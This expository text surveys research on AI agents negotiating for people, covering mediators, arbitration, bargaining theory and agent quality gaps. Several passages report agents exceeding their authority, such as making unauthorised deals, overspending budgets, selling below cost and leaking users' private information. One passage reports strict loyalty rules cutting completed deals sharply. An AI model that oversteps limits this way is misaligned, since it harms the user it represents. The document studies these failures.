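People also differ in how well they can tell a delegate what to do. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Their bonus rose with how much of the $4,000 their agents won. Other participants negotiated the same sale in pairs, without agents.

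Everyone had the same goal, so differences in taste couldn't explain differences in results. Results varied at least as much between agents as between people, who most often split the surplus equally. The text of the instructions accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation, whereas if delegation had evened out human differences, only the language model's randomness should have been left. The writers' measured characteristics, including demographics and personality, accounted for about 17 per cent. The agents had no information about who had written their instructions, so these characteristics must have affected the results through the wording.

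Delegation also changed who did well. According to notes by Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk by Imas on the study, there was a gap between men's and women's results in both settings, but in opposite directions. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own goals "machine fluency". Someone can have this ability without being good at haggling, or the reverse.

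Bronevetsky's notes suggest that the differences should shrink as developers train agents specifically to negotiate. So far, switching to better models has had little effect. An interview might help more, because the user wouldn't have to know in advance what good instructions contain. The participants in this study had to write theirs unprompted. In one way, though, their task was easier than that of most real users, because the researchers had told them what to want, whereas the tenant has to work out how much she cares about the length of the lease before she can explain it.

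### Adviser, coach or delegate

A user can avoid some of these losses by making the final decisions herself. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues used the chip-trading game to test what users give up by doing this. They put 243 people into groups of three, and each group played three games in random order. One game offered an adviser, one a coach and one a delegate, all built on the same model.

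On each turn, players could choose their own move or let the AI delegate choose for them. The delegate explained its choice, but players couldn't veto it.

The table compares each kind of help with groups of people who had no AI, which reached 0.537 of the maximum surplus.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in group surplus | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Adjusted p-value | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
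| Share of offers for which players used the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Share of players who would choose it for future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |

The remaining 21 per cent of players wanted no AI at all.

The delegate's result is promising but unproven. If delegates made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time, which is below the usual 5 per cent cut-off. But the researchers made three comparisons, which raised the odds that at least one would show such a gap by chance. Correcting for this roughly tripled the figure to 10 per cent, which is above the cut-off.

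The comparison with groups without AI also calls for caution because those groups came from an earlier experiment. Recruitment and pay were the same, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to play with or without AI. Groups with access to a delegate reached about 0.62, compared with 0.595 for simulated groups made up entirely of the AI agent, even though people used the delegate for only half of their offers. People and the agent may make up for each other's weaknesses, but the difference could also be due to luck.

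Zhu and colleagues describe a mismatch between what people preferred and what worked best. Players who chose the adviser often said it was effective, and many also mentioned trust and control. Their choice looks reasonable because the instructions deliberately didn't mention that the AI had outperformed people at this game, and someone who has no evidence of a delegate's ability has good reason to check its work.

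### Did other players benefit?

In the delegate games, players who never used the delegate to make an offer did best. They averaged 0.218 of the maximum group surplus each, compared with 0.201 for players who did and 0.179 for players in groups without AI. Zhu and colleagues think this happened because the delegates proposed larger and less even trades, which created more value and left more of it for whoever accepted. They estimate that about half of the total benefit went to people who hadn't delegated.

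If this is right, one person's delegate can improve the offers that everyone else receives. But the evidence is even weaker than for the main result. The p-value for the non-users' gain is 0.054 in one analysis and 0.033 in another, and correcting the first for multiple comparisons raises it to 0.16. The "non-users" may also have used the delegate to answer offers, since they are defined only by whether they used it to make them.

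Non-users had chosen to play without help, so they may have been better at the game. Players who wanted no AI in future found the games less demanding, and people who found them less demanding tended to earn more. But non-users did not do especially well when the available help was an adviser (0.162) or a coach (0.191), though those comparisons are also uncertain and different people may have opted out each time. A better test would be to choose at random which members of a group could delegate.

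### What human edits removed

The adviser did poorly even though it ran on the same model as the delegate. Zhu and colleagues argue that this was because people filtered out the most valuable offers. When players asked the adviser for an offer, they sent it unchanged 71 per cent of the time. With the coach, they kept their own original offer 70 per cent of the time and their original answer to someone else's offer 96 per cent of the time, even when the AI disagreed. The best trades were often lopsided, and people who like one-for-one swaps may have distrusted them.

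But the number of edits can't explain the whole gap. Players used the adviser for 55 per cent of their offers and left 71 per cent of those unchanged, so about 39 per cent of all offers came straight from the AI, compared with 49 per cent with the delegate. If the benefit had been proportional to the number of unedited AI offers, the adviser would have produced about four-fifths of the delegate's gain, or 0.067. It produced 0.006. Either people removed the offers that mattered most, or much of the gap is due to chance.

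The first explanation has some support. The delegate's offers were the only ones that gave the people who accepted them significantly more than offers made without AI. This is a real drawback of control, but the game left out control's main benefit. The researchers had set a cash value for every chip, so players had no unstated wishes that an edit could protect. When the tenant changes "two years" to "one year" in a draft offer, that edit may be the only thing that brings her possible move into the negotiation. To weigh the benefits of editing against its drawbacks, researchers would need to study people with preferences of their own and ask them months later whether they still stood by the deal.

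### Between full control and none

A spending limit is the easiest form of partial control to enforce, because ordinary software can check a price before the delegate agrees to it. Liu tried such a check on one model, and it stopped nearly all unauthorised deals. But it didn't significantly raise the share of negotiations that the model handled properly from start to finish, because it didn't stop the model from revealing private information.

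Liu also gave the model strict instructions from PrincipalBench. This test, from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), measures whether agents stay loyal without refusing their users' reasonable requests. With these instructions, the model committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 per cent.

A price limit also leaves the other terms unchecked. A two-year lease at 1,550 would pass the tenant's check even if it included a 3,120 fee for leaving early. A delegate that makes many small purchases can stay within the limit on each one and still spend far more than its user intended, so the user also needs a limit on the total.

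Forethought suggests that a delegate should go back to its user when a question is important enough and the delegate isn't confident of her answer. One way to make this precise is to have it ask whenever

*q* × *L* > *c*,

where *q* is the probability that it has misjudged what she wants, *L* is what the mistake would cost her, and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. Suppose an interruption costs her the equivalent of 10. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the delegate is wrong about her preferred payment date, and a mistake would cost her 15, the expected loss is 3 and it shouldn't ask. Choosing the two-year lease would cost her 2,040 if she moved after one, so it should ask about that unless it is more than 99.5 per cent sure that she will stay.

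The weakness of this rule is that the delegate estimates *q* itself, and an overconfident delegate will ask too rarely. High stakes provide some protection. Even if the delegate put the chance of a move at 2 per cent when it was really 65, it would calculate an expected loss of about 41 and still ask. This protection depends on the delegate recognising the stakes. It can find an exit fee in the lease, but not how much she would miss her neighbours.

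A veto window would let the delegate reach a provisional deal that takes effect unless the user cancels it within, say, 24 hours. Zhu and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. It would add one delay at the end, whereas approving every offer could add one in each round. The tenant could also react to an actual lease, which helps if she discovers her preferences by seeing outcomes.

But silence would count as consent, so someone who doesn't check her messages would in effect have delegated everything. The landlord would also have to hold the flat for a tenant who could still walk away, and he might charge for this or demand the same right. The veto window must also close at a definite time. Otherwise the other side could face what happened in the North Carolina case, where the landlord's office disowned an extension days after its AI agent had granted it.

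These designs work best together. The tenant could let her delegate settle the payment date alone, give herself a day to cancel any rent change it agrees to within her limits, and require her explicit approval for anything expensive to undo, such as a longer lease.

### Values that people refuse to trade

In an MIT thesis, *Preserving Human Autonomy in AI-Mediated Negotiations*, Chen (2025) found that AI negotiators in simulated negotiations were good at trading ordinary interests but struggled with "sacred" values, which are moral principles that people treat as non-negotiable. The AI negotiators tended to oversimplify the moral reasoning involved. Chen recommends that a person check the results.

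The difficulty starts with how a delegate represents preferences. Suppose the landlord offers to take 100 a month off the rent if the tenant leaves the tenants' association. If her delegate converts everything into money and values her membership at 80 a month, it will accept. If she raised that value to 500, the delegate would still give up her membership for a high enough offer. She needs a rule that her membership isn't for sale, but she may not have thought to set one because nobody had offered her money for it before.

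The other safeguards could fail here too. The deal lowers her rent, so it stays within any spending limit, and a delegate that sees it as a clear gain has no reason to ask her about it. It would be safer for the delegate to consult her about any kind of term she hasn't already discussed with it, however good the price. Leases rarely contain unusual terms, so this shouldn't mean many extra questions.

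The delegate should consult the tenant before it responds to the landlord at all, because asking her to approve the final deal may be too late. If it replies "make it 150", it has already told the landlord that she would trade her membership for money, even if she later rejects the deal.

People sometimes say they are refusing on principle when they really want a better offer, so an AI delegate can't always tell whether a user who says "never" means it. If it wrongly takes the user at their word, it may miss a deal, though the user can relax the rule next time. But a delegate that mistakes a real refusal for a bluff may trade away something the user would never have agreed to give up.

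## AI mediators, private information and enforceable agreements

Two skilled delegates can fail to agree on a lease that both their users would have signed. Suppose the tenant would pay up to 1,600 and the landlord would accept 1,540. Each delegate hides its user's limit, because revealing it would invite the other side to push for that figure. If the tenant's delegate refuses to go above 1,530 and the landlord's refuses to go below 1,610, the talks end without a deal.

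A mediator given both limits would find the overlap at once. In Forethought's design, the delegates talk through a neutral AI mediator run by a trusted third party. Each side can give the mediator information in confidence. The mediator looks for deals that everyone involved would consider good and proposes them to the delegates, which take them back to their users. Developers would train the mediator to find fair deals and to minimize the parties' incentive to mislead it.

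The mediator's proposal can reveal a party's secret limit. If the mediator always suggests the midpoint, here 1,570, the landlord can work out from his own limit of 1,540 that the tenant's is 1,600. This does little harm if they both sign, but if she turns the deal down, he knows how far he can push her. The mediator could instead pick a rent at random between the two limits, which would reveal less.

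The organisation running the mediator could also leak the parties' private information. When the stakes are high, Forethought suggests using cryptographic protection and code that anyone can inspect, but it says that security this strong isn't possible today. It recommends practising on small matters, such as the temperature of an office, where a leak would do little damage. Confidentiality can also hide deals that harm outsiders.

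Forethought describes a similar tool for groups of 3 to 300 people. The system interviews everyone briefly in private, maps where they agree and disagree, and proposes a statement or a next step. People then approve the proposal or complain, and if they complain, the system tries again. Researchers have tested something close to this.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a divided group can endorse. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his theory of how people reach understanding through discussion. The procedure has four steps:

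1. Each participant writes down an opinion on a social or political question.
2. One language model drafts possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how far the participants would endorse each draft, and the system uses the predictions to choose.
3. Participants read the chosen statement and write critiques of it.
4. The system uses the critiques to write a revised statement.

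The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators, but the overall preference was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

Tessler and colleagues found that groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after people simply shared their opinions with one another. The system's first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), it tended to give minority views too much weight, perhaps because people who dislike a statement have more to write about it.

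Endorsing a statement is much easier than making a deal, because endorsing requires nobody to give anything up. The landlord and all his tenants could agree that "the building should be well maintained" without settling who pays for the roof. Participants also had little reason to hide their real opinions, while a tenant has a good reason to hide the highest rent she would pay.

Some critics object to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that a system which optimises for consensus may undermine the purpose of deliberation. On this view, people deliberate to reason freely with one another, and Habermas never argued that they should be steered towards agreement. The objection is fair when such a system is used to decide what a town should believe about immigration, but it has less force when neighbours must make a decision about the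 roof by a deadline.

People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study didn't test how people reacted to the AI's actual work, so good experiences might change their minds. Taking part also requires time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them, which would save time but bring back the difficulty of representing someone faithfully.

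### Mediating a quarrel

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediation where the parties did have to give something up. In the scenario, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies.

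The researchers recruited 164 people to play the seller, while GPT-4o always played the buyer. Sellers had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The 50 human mediators were recruited online and had no special training. In the AI version, a small model read each message and rated the need to step in from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, a larger model wrote a message to both sides.

Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues by importance. The buyer had 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping the bad review up. Suppose a seller put 60 points on having that review removed and 20 on keeping the money. If the seller gave a full refund and the buyer took down the review, the seller would gain a net 40 points and the buyer 43, but an angry pair could easily miss this trade.

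The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the novice human mediators did, and suggested significantly more trade-offs. It is less clear that they produced better deals. Their advantage in joint gains seemed to grow when there was more room for trade-offs, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Trained human mediators might also have done better than the novices.

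The sellers' priorities changed during the dispute. The correlation between their rankings before and after it was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. A mediator that relies on the priorities people gave it at the start may therefore find them a good deal on terms that now matter less to them.

Both the human and the AI mediators could see how many points each side had given to each issue. In real disputes, mediators have to ask, and people may not answer honestly.

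### Why a perfect mediator would still miss deals

If the tenant and landlord expect the mediator to split the difference, she can lower the rent by understating the most she would pay, and he can raise it by overstating the least he would accept. When both do this, the mediator may find no rent that both would accept, even when one exists.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mediator can fully solve this problem. Suppose a buyer knows what a good is worth to her, a seller knows what it would cost him to part with it, and neither knows for certain that the buyer's value is higher. No procedure can then do all of the following:

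- complete every trade in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost
- make honesty the best policy for both sides
- leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part
- manage without an outside subsidy

The standard example shows the size of this loss. The buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade is worthwhile when *v* exceeds *c*, which happens half the time, and the average gap is then 1/3. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would therefore be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

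To make the buyer honest, the mediator has to charge her a price that doesn't depend on her report whenever she trades. For every worthwhile trade to happen, she must be able to trade by reporting any value above the seller's cost, *c*, so her price has to be *c*. By the same reasoning, the seller has to receive the buyer's value, *v*. The mediator therefore loses *v* − *c* on every trade. Its average loss is 1/6, which equals the average value the trades create.

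The best rule without a subsidy allows a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. The lowest value the buyer can report and still trade is now *c* + 1/4, so that is her price, and the seller receives *v* − 1/4. The mediator's loss on each trade is

(*v* − 1/4) − (*c* + 1/4) = (*v* − *c*) − 1/2.

The average gap among the trades that the rule allows is exactly 1/2, so the mediator breaks even on average. With *g* for the gap *v* − *c*, the expected gain is

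∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 9/64, from *g* = 1/4 to *g* = 1,

where 1 − *g* reflects the fact that large gaps are less likely than small ones. Since 9/64 divided by 1/6 is 27/32, the best rule captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. It blocks about 44 per cent of worthwhile trades, but these are the ones worth least.

A rule that lets people lie can do no better. Suppose both sides submit sealed prices and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed such procedures in 1983, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) builds on their work to study how AI models bargain. In one equilibrium, a buyer with a value of 0.8 offers about 0.62 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 asks for 0.65, so they miss a trade worth 0.2. Across all values and costs, lying in this equilibrium blocks the same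 trades as the honest rule.

Greater intelligence doesn't remove the limit, because the proof already assumes that both sides reason perfectly and puts no limit on the mediator's ability. Better delegates could make things worse if today's users are often too honest or too clumsy to lie to their advantage. Forethought accepts that people will sometimes benefit from misleading a mediator, unless the mediator gives up many good deals. It hopes for designs in which lying seldom helps, gains little, or helps only in circumstances that are hard to identify. The last of these hopes is the weakest, since a more capable delegate would be better at identifying those circumstances.

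But the limit often matters less than the example suggests. If everyone knows that the seller's cost is at most 0.4 and the buyer's value is at least 0.6, a fixed price of 0.5 suits both and neither gains by lying. Many lease renewals are like this, because moving is expensive for the tenant and the landlord loses rent on an empty flat. Negotiating several issues together can also help. A tenant can easily exaggerate how much she cares about one term, but she can't put every term first if the mediator asks her to rank ten.

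### Checking the facts, and what it costs in privacy

The theorem applies only while the facts remain private. If the mediator could read and verify the landlord's accounts and the tenant's payslips, neither side could mislead it about them. In the standard example, fully verifying *v* and *c* would raise the expected gain from 9/64 back to 1/6.

Forethought describes how an AI auditor could do such checks. The parties agree on the questions, and the auditor reads all the relevant records and sends both sides a report. The operator then deletes the records. The auditor would have to be extremely reliable, and it could verify only what somebody had recorded. For example, it could use a payslip to check how much the tenant can afford, but it couldn't check how much she likes the flat.

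Verification can leave someone worse off if it applies only to her. Suppose the mediator can check the buyer's value but not the seller's cost. To secure every worthwhile trade while giving the seller no reason to misstate his cost, it has to pay him the buyer's full value. He will then sell whenever his cost is below that value, which is efficient, but he keeps the entire gain. A tenant who lets a mediator see her bank account therefore has reason to ask what the landlord will disclose in return.

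Voluntary disclosure can also pressure people who would rather keep their affairs private. If tenants with small incomes can prove that they can't pay more than 1,560, many will. The landlord may then assume that anyone who offers no proof can afford more, so a tenant who withholds her bank statements only because she dislikes sharing them will also face a higher demand.

Who receives the facts also matters. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied how much AI agents knew about one another in three kinds of market. In one, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price at the same time. A computer matched the highest offers with the lowest asking prices, and a pair traded if the buyer had offered at least what the seller asked.

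Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only how the others ranked, but 64.1 per cent when they knew everyone's exact values and costs. Grok 4.7's results fell from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent. Agents demanded more when they knew how much the other side could bear, and buyers offered less than sellers would accept.

In another market, where two agents swapped two kinds of goods, more information helped one model and hurt another. Giving the agents exact values lowered the gains from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent of the maximum with GPT-6 Sol but raised them from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. Some agents need the details to find a good trade, while others find one anyway and use the details to push for a larger share.

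These results favour sharing private information with a mediator but not with the other side. When Erdogan and colleagues gave a mediator complete information, it came close to the best possible result. Direct talks did better than mediation when information was scarce, so using a mediator may be worse than negotiating directly if people don't trust it with the facts.

### Making a deal hold

Suppose the tenant accepts 1,560 because the landlord promises to mend the bathroom ceiling by March. The repair would cost him 500. If he doesn't do it, she could sue, but a court case would cost her more than she could win. He knows this, so she has little reason to rely on his promise.

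An escrow account, which holds money that neither side can take out alone, could change that. The landlord might put in 700, which the tenant receives if the ceiling still leaks in March. If they disagree about whether it does, a cheap arbitrator decides. Suppose the arbitrator catches a broken promise 80 per cent of the time. By skipping the repair, the landlord saves 500 but expects to lose 0.8 × 700 = 560, so he is better off making the repair. If the arbitrator caught only 60 per cent of broken promises, his expected loss would be 420 and he would skip it. The deposit would then have to be more than 833 to make him keep his word.

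In Forethought's design for AI arbitration, the system reads the contract before any dispute arises, explains how it interprets the terms, and asks both sides to confirm them. If the parties later disagree, the system collects documents, interviews both sides, simulates a debate between reasonable views of the case, and gives a decision with reasons. An escrow account then pays out automatically. The system adds a small penalty if someone very probably faked evidence.

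The loser can appeal. A small fee buys a deeper automated review that considers new evidence. A larger fee adds human auditors, and the case can eventually go to court. Rising fees discourage hopeless appeals but favour whoever has more money, such as a landlord who can take a dispute over 700 further than most tenants can.

Language models can already do basic versions of most of these steps. Forethought has doubts about their judgement when stakes are high, their ability to weigh conflicting evidence about the physical world, and whether anyone can prove that they are neutral. The leaking ceiling is an example of the second problem, because each side may send photographs and the system can't go and look. Disputes that take place entirely online would be easier to start with.

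The closest existing service is much more cautious. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, which opened in November 2025, handles two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in. The AI summarises the case, the parties correct the summary, and the AI then analyses the issues and drafts an award. The parties never see this draft. A human arbitrator reviews it, changes it if necessary and makes the decision.

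The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent. However, the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The advertised savings therefore need more evidence. The slow start shows that getting people to accept an AI's role may take longer than building the system.

Ordinary arbitration also gives the loser far less chance to appeal than Forethought envisages. According to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*, the association's rules usually let an arbitrator correct only clerical or arithmetical mistakes after issuing an award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant asked an American federal court to overturn an award, alleging that the arbitrator had let AI do his job. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it didn't decide how much an arbitrator may rely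 on AI.

Agents can also write their agreements as smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that make payments when certain conditions hold. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, the researcher Samuele Marro describes a project in which AI agents negotiated contracts and enforced them this way. A smart contract can guarantee that the tenant receives 700 if the ceiling leaks, but somebody still has to report whether it leaks, so Marro's claim that such enforcement "cannot be undermined" is too strong.

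A clear record of the terms would help too. National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* describes the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that ties a digital fingerprint of the contract to the payment, so either side can later prove which terms applied. The protocol does not determine whether the contract is enforceable, which is the open question in the North Carolina eviction case.

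Better infrastructure is being developed, though it is behind schedule. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has a budget of nearly £50 million for tools that would let AI agents negotiate and verify agreements securely on people's behalf. By October 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed seven active projects on open-source tools, including one by Marro on designing the rules for how agents interact. Two other teams were working on theory, including AI models that can prove their own answers correct. The programme is still taking applications.

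The main test will be the Arena, a site in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trade, make payments and operate machines. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will win rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA originally planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects early 2027. So far, there is little evidence on how well mediators, monitoring and automatic enforcement work together against capable opponents trying to cheat.

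### Commitments that help and commitments that collide

Talks might still fail even if everyone could verify everything. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, there is no private information and every commitment is fully believable. Each agent chooses a program that sets what it demands and what it does if there is no deal. The program can depend on the other agent's program.

This can help people who are afraid to go first. Suppose the landlord would install new heating if he knew the tenant would stay for three years, and she would stay if she knew he would install it. Each delegate could commit to agree only if the other's program also agrees, so that neither side risks committing alone and both get what they want.

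A mediator's commitments can also help. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, by Madmon and Tennenholtz, gives an example in which two firms choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a fixed format. If both choose ordinary language, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the fixed format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, their agents misunderstand each other and each firm loses 2.

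Suppose the mediator promises 8 to any firm that chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't, so that the firm would end up with 6 instead of −2. Ordinary language is then the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. The promise works only if the firms believe that the mediator would pay.

Believable commitments make threats more dangerous for the same reason. Suppose a landlord threatens to leave the flat empty for six months unless the tenant pays 1,650. She could ignore the threat if he were free to back down, but not if his delegate provably couldn't. She could protect herself with a delegate that provably never gives in to threats. He would then have no reason to threaten her, provided he learned of this before committing his own delegate. Otherwise, she would have to move and he would have an empty flat.

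The order in which agents learn about each other's commitments therefore matters, and they may try to manipulate it. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can refuse to learn what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing early. If both refuse, they may commit to incompatible demands and lose a deal that would have suited both.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Changing the rules for everyone can reduce such losses, but it can also leave somebody worse off. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, a platform bans a tool that gives one of two parties more bargaining power. The total gain rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the gain of the party that loses the tool falls from 3.90 to 3.85, which gives it a reason to oppose the ban.

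A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a *safe* Pareto improvement in 2021. It is a change to the instructions users give their delegates that produces a Pareto improvement however the original bargaining would have turned out. Users don't need to predict who would have won or how likely a conflict was.

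Suppose renewing the lease would create a surplus of 1,000, and each delegate can either insist on 700 or be flexible. If both insist, the dispute ends in court and costs each side 400. Before the talks, the tenant and the landlord agree that if both delegates insist, they will part without going to court. They also instruct the delegates to bargain exactly as if both insisting would still cost each side 400.

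| What the delegates do | Landlord and tenant get, without the agreement | Landlord and tenant get, with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both are flexible | 500 and 500 | 500 and 500 |
| Only the landlord's insists | 700 and 300 | 700 and 300 |
| Only the tenant's insists | 300 and 700 | 300 and 700 |
| Both insist | −400 and −400 | 0 and 0 |

The delegates behave as before, so the probability of each row is unchanged. Neither side does worse in any row, and both do better in the last row.

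The instruction to bargain as before is essential. Let *p* be the probability that the other delegate insists. Insisting earns 700(1 − *p*) − 400*p* on average, and being flexible earns 500(1 − *p*) + 300*p*. These are equal when *p* is 2/9, so if each delegate insists about 22 per cent of the time, neither can gain by changing how often it insists. They clash in about 5 per cent of negotiations, and each user gets about 456 on average.

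If the delegates bargain as before, each user's average rises to about 475. If they instead take into account that a clash no longer causes a loss, they become bolder. The balance point rises to 40 per cent, they clash 16 per cent of the time, and each user's average falls to 420, leaving both users worse off than before.

Developers might achieve this with a surrogate goal, which means training a delegate to care about some harmless event as much as about a real loss. In the example, the tenant's delegate would dislike a peaceful parting as much as a court case that cost her 400. Someone who wanted to threaten her would then threaten to part peacefully, and carrying out the threat would do her much less harm. DiGiovanni lists surrogate goals among the commitments AI systems might learn to make. He also mentions software that separates an agent's original demands from its rules for renegotiating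 when demands clash.

For now this is mostly theory. Each side would have to verify that the other's delegate bargained as before, because a landlord could sign the agreement and then secretly tell his delegate to insist every time. The agreement also preserves any advantage either side already has. If the landlord's delegate usually gets 700 because the tenant's delegate usually gives way, it will keep getting 700, and the tenant will gain only protection from a court case that rarely happened.

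## When one side has the better agent

A landlord may usually get his way simply because he paid for a better AI agent than his tenant did. An agent quality gap is a difference in negotiating ability between the AI agents that represent different people. When two agents negotiate with each other, this gap can matter more than how well either would do against a person or a theoretical ideal. The most realistic evidence of how much people lose when they have the worse agent comes from a week of trading in an office.

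### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025 Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions and gave every agent $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging platform, without checking back with their users. The short interviews left out a lot, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

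Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the four markets was real, and all its agents ran on Opus. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and swapped them. Participants learned which market was real, and that the models had differed, only after filling in a survey.

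In the mixed markets, people made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when its owner had Opus and $38 when the owner had Haiku.

On these estimates, an item costs about $5 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus, a difference equal to a quarter of the average price. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 effect of the buyer's model on the same item, so the two groups of buyers were probably buying different goods. The same-item estimates may also be slightly too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have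 picked better ones.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Chance could easily produce that split, though the group was too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. Unlike these participants, who could compare both results, people in an ordinary market see only the deal they got.

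Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and most of the difference disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers paid no less. Instructions mattered far more in the experiment by Imas and colleagues, perhaps because the researchers did not interview participants first.

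The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap goods with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't design the market to be especially competitive. Anthropic tested only its own models and has since released much stronger ones, so the dollar figures will date quickly. The more lasting lesson is that two models sold by the same company at the same time can differ enough to change what their users pay.

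### Strong and weak agents in simulated sales

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured similar gaps with more expensive goods and models from several companies. Each of nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. They negotiated over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Buyers had one of five budgets, ranging from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the buyer could not cover the seller's cost, so a good agent would walk away.

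The researchers measured the gap's effect on price by having DeepSeek-R1, the strong agent, negotiate against three weaker ones. The table compares the resulting prices with those from DeepSeek-R1 negotiating against itself.

| Weaker agent | Extra price it paid as buyer | Fall in price when it was the seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

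The paper treats the right-hand column as the seller's lost profit, but the figures are falls in the sale price. The percentage loss of profit would be much larger. If a dealer buys a car for 80 and would have sold it for 100, a 14 per cent lower price cuts the profit from 20 to 6, a 70 per cent loss. The average sale in this comparison was over $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect houses.

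The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model moved it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. This may be because the retail price gave even weak buyers a reference point, while a weak seller could be talked down towards its cost.

Weaker agents also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B went over its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8 per cent as a seller. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 1.7 and 0.5 per cent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of an agent whose user wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent got the price down from the usual $1,000 to $900 and bought the phone.

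No agent overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so this mistake affects people with less money. Agents with large budgets instead settled too soon, tending to accept any price within the budget. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. Some of these agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price.

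A user could guard against this by giving her agent a lower limit than her real one, but she might then miss a deal she would have taken. A software check on spending wouldn't help, because a bad price within the budget looks like any other purchase.

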